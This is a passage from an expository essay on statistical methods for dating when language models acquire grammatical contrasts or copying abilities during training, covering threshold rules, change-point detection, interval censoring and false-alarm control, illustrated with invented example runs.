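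| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Interval above chance | | | | | | 2,000 |
| Greatest acceleration | 512 | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 512 |

Three of the rules give step 2,000, but only because the median of the five separate dates happens to fall there. Any threshold from 60% to just under 88% gives the same five dates for the separate runs, while the date for the average can be step 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000, depending on the threshold within that range.

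A worse problem with the interval rule is that its date depends on the number of runs. With ten runs in the same proportions (two like A, two like B and so on), the interval would first exclude chance at step 1,000. With fifteen, it would first exclude chance at step 512, when the best run scores 52%. Adding runs makes the average more precise, so the rule can detect smaller departures from 50%. It dates the point when the average first differs detectably from guessing, which may be long before most runs have learned anything useful.

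The acceleration rule finds the last checkpoint before each jump, so its dates are one checkpoint earlier than those of the threshold rule. It gives the date of the earliest runs when applied to the average. Its dates also depend on how we measure time. If we measure acceleration over a fixed 256 steps and interpolate linearly between checkpoints, run D's onset moves from step 1,000 to step 512, because its small early gain took fewer steps than its main jump.

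Rules can disagree by much more than one checkpoint on real grammar curves. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a single model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words for 30,800 steps. They tracked the gap in perplexity between BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and dated changes in it with two methods. The first, called CUSUM, looks for the checkpoint where the average gap afterwards differs most from the average gap before:

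$$\hat t=\arg\max_t\left|\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}\delta_i-\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\delta_i\right|$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the gap at checkpoint $i$ and $T$ is the number of checkpoints. The second method, from the software library ruptures, splits the curve into segments that are as uniform as possible.

On seven of the eight determiner-noun paradigms, CUSUM dated the change to step 20,000 and ruptures dated it to step 6,850. On a paradigm for questions about objects, CUSUM gave step 350 and ruptures gave step 9,750, so neither method consistently gives the earlier date.

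Manna and colleagues preferred CUSUM because it separated their groups of early and late paradigms more clearly. I don't find this a strong reason, because they had formed the groups from the same curves, based on whether the gap had the right sign early and late in training. A method that agrees with those groups isn't necessarily more accurate. CUSUM also gives every checkpoint equal weight, and their checkpoints were much denser early in training.

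With the invented runs, the method gives a clear date for run A but not for the average of all five. For run A, the difference between the two averages is 41 points if we split the curve after step 512 and at most 31 points anywhere else. For the five-run average, the difference is 31.3 points after step 512 and 31.4 after step 1,000, so a tiny change in one score could move the date.

Rules based on a run's own best score are vulnerable to outliers. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) dated when models learned to continue repeated sequences. Howe first set the threshold at half of each run's maximum score, but this rule failed when one Pythia run had an outlier late in training. Howe then switched to a fixed threshold that a run must pass at two evaluations in a row.

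For the five invented runs, acquisition time corrected for chance gives the same onset dates as the 75% threshold, but run B passes at step 1,000 by only 0.2 points. Requiring a run to pass at two checkpoints in a row would leave run E's onset unconfirmed, because the last checkpoint is at step 4,000.

### Brackets instead of dates

Run A didn't necessarily learn the contrast *at* step 1,000. We know only that its accuracy crossed 75% somewhere after step 512 and no later than step 1,000. Statisticians call such a time *interval-censored*:

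$$T_r\in(L_r,R_r]$$

$T_r$ is the onset in run $r$, $L_r$ is the last checkpoint before the run crosses the threshold, and $R_r$ is the first one after it, assuming the run crosses only once. The average onset of the five runs is between about step 1,005, if every onset is as early as possible, and step 2,000, if every onset is as late as possible. We can't narrow this range by adding test sentences or using better statistics.

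A common compromise is to use the midpoint of each bracket, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* does. This gives 756, 756, 1,500, 1,500 and 3,000, with an average of 1,502. Midpoints are reasonable for a plot, but they look like exact dates and can mislead a later analysis. *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring* reports simulations that estimate how several factors affect when an event happens. In one setting, 95% intervals based on midpoints never covered the true values of two coefficients in 200 repetitions. A method that used the full brackets covered them 96.5% and 80.5% of the time.

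This is an extreme case. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* defends using midpoints and right-hand endpoints as practical because they work with existing software and give a direct formula for the standard error.

The main alternative is Turnbull's method, which estimates the share of events that have happened by each time without choosing a date inside the bracket. When all runs have the same checkpoints, this only requires counting the runs that have learned the contrast by each checkpoint. In the example, 0% have learned it by step 512, 40% by step 1,000, 80% by step 2,000 and 100% by step 4,000. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* notes the important assumption that censoring carries no information about the event. Pythia's fixed schedule satisfies this assumption, but saving extra checkpoints only when a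 run seems about to improve might violate it.

The study of attention patterns used a binary search to avoid testing every checkpoint. The search tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that can't contain the onset, and repeats, so about eight tests can replace 154. This works only if a run never loses the ability after gaining it, which the researchers verified for their tasks. It would be risky for BLiMP, where Bunzeck and Zarrieß found that accuracy can fall during training.

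Sometimes a model's first checkpoint comes too late to date the onset and can show only that it happened earlier. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when models form the attention heads that copy repeated sequences. They fitted connected straight lines to each curve and took the first bend as the onset. They couldn't use the OLMo models, whose earliest checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.

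### False alarms and whole-curve bands

Closer checkpoints narrow the brackets, but each extra test is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a model never learns a contrast, and we check at 20 checkpoints whether the 95% interval lies above chance. Each check has a 2.5% probability of a false alarm. If the checks were independent, the probability of at least one would be

$$1-0.975^{20}=40\%$$

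With all 154 Pythia checkpoints, the chance of at least one false positive would be 98% if the checks were independent. Neighbouring checkpoints give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it still grows with the number of checks. Requiring two positive results in a row would reduce the 40% to about 1% if the checks were independent, and by less if they weren't.

A high fixed threshold also helps if the test is large enough. A run that guesses on 1,000 independent pairs will practically never exceed 75%. On 20 pairs, it has a 0.6% chance of doing so at each check, and about a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 154 independent checks.

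Howe measured false alarms directly by training models that couldn't learn to copy. The signal was an attention head that attends to the previous token, which normally forms before copying begins. It never appeared in ten runs on text without repetition. But in another artificial language, where attending to the previous token was useful for something other than copying, it appeared in all ten runs where the model couldn't learn to copy. A low false-alarm rate on one kind of text may therefore not hold for another. A similar control for grammar would be harder to build, because a model might learn a construction missing from its training text from related ones.

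The shaded bands in published plots can be *pointwise*, with a separate 95% interval at each checkpoint. The true average curve can then fall outside the band at one or more checkpoints in more than 5% of repetitions. With five checkpoints, the band is only guaranteed to contain the whole curve in at least 75% of repetitions.

The simplest *whole-curve* band divides the permitted 5% error evenly among the checkpoints, so five checkpoints each get a 99% interval. At step 2,000, the interval for the average becomes 52% to 116%, with its lower end barely above chance. If we had tested 20 checkpoints, the interval would start at 37%, and the interval rule would move the onset to step 4,000. Guarding against false alarms therefore tends to make the estimated onset later. The correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring checkpoints give similar results.

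Brain researchers often use permutation tests to account for this similarity. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* compares accuracy over time with a chance level of 50%, much as a grammar study does. The test randomly flips each participant's whole curve around 50% and records how long a stretch of apparently significant results arises by luck.

If we treated the five runs as participants, there would be only $2^5=32$ ways to assign the signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/32, or about 6%, so the test could never be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs, the minimum would be about 0.2%.

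Even a significant cluster-based permutation test doesn't date the onset. Rousselet (2024) points out in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* that these tests give one p-value to a whole stretch of time and don't control errors at its first point. An earlier simulation that Rousselet discusses suggested that the estimated onsets are late on average and vary a lot.

### Comparing two abilities

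Suppose the same five runs first exceed 75% on a second, easier contrast at steps 512, 512, 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000. (These dates are invented too.) For simplicity, take the checkpoint dates at face value:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contrast | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 479 to 3,521 |
| Second contrast | 512 | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,005 | 251 to 1,759 |
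| Difference | 488 | 488 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 995 | 229 to 1,762 |

In every run, the model learned the second contrast before the first, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two dates excludes zero. Subtracting within each run removes much of the variation that the two dates share, as in paired comparisons of accuracy. The intervals for the separate dates overlap a great deal, but this does not show that the models learn the contrasts at about the same time. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists that inference among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

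The brackets still limit how precisely we can measure the delay between two onsets. Run C learned the second contrast between steps 512 and 1,000 and the first between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The order is certain, but the delay could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 1,500 steps. The interval in the last row does not include this uncertainty.

When both abilities first appear at the same checkpoint, we can't tell which came first. Howe found that five Pythia models all began to copy sequences at the same tested checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, and considered this consistent with an onset that depends only on the training settings. That may be right, but the previous checkpoint was at about 1.07 billion tokens, so the models' onsets could differ by up to about a billion tokens.

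Howe trained thirty small models with the same settings, and they learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a range of 1,750 steps. The previous-token head always formed 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, a range of only 300, so the gap within a run varied much less than the onset of copying. Halving the learning rate made this gap 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs with various settings, the head typically formed about 84% of the way to the onset of copying. A ratio may therefore be more stable than a difference in steps when comparing models that learn at different speeds.

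### Runs without an onset, and what to report

Some runs never reach the threshold. If run E had stayed at 56%, its onset would be "after step 4,000, if ever". Leaving it out would lower the average onset from step 2,000 to step 1,500, making the models seem to learn faster because one had failed. The median of all five runs would still be step 2,000, because E would still come last.

An ability can also disappear. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters partly lost its copying heads late in training, according to Howe. A dating rule should therefore state whether a later decline cancels an onset.

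For the original five runs, a sound claim could read: "We tested steps 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and dated onset to the first of these checkpoints with accuracy above 75%. Runs A and B crossed this threshold between steps 512 and 1,000, C and D between 1,000 and 2,000, and E between 2,000 and 4,000. The median onset was between steps 1,000 and 2,000. No run fell below the threshold afterwards." With the full accuracy table, readers could apply a different threshold.
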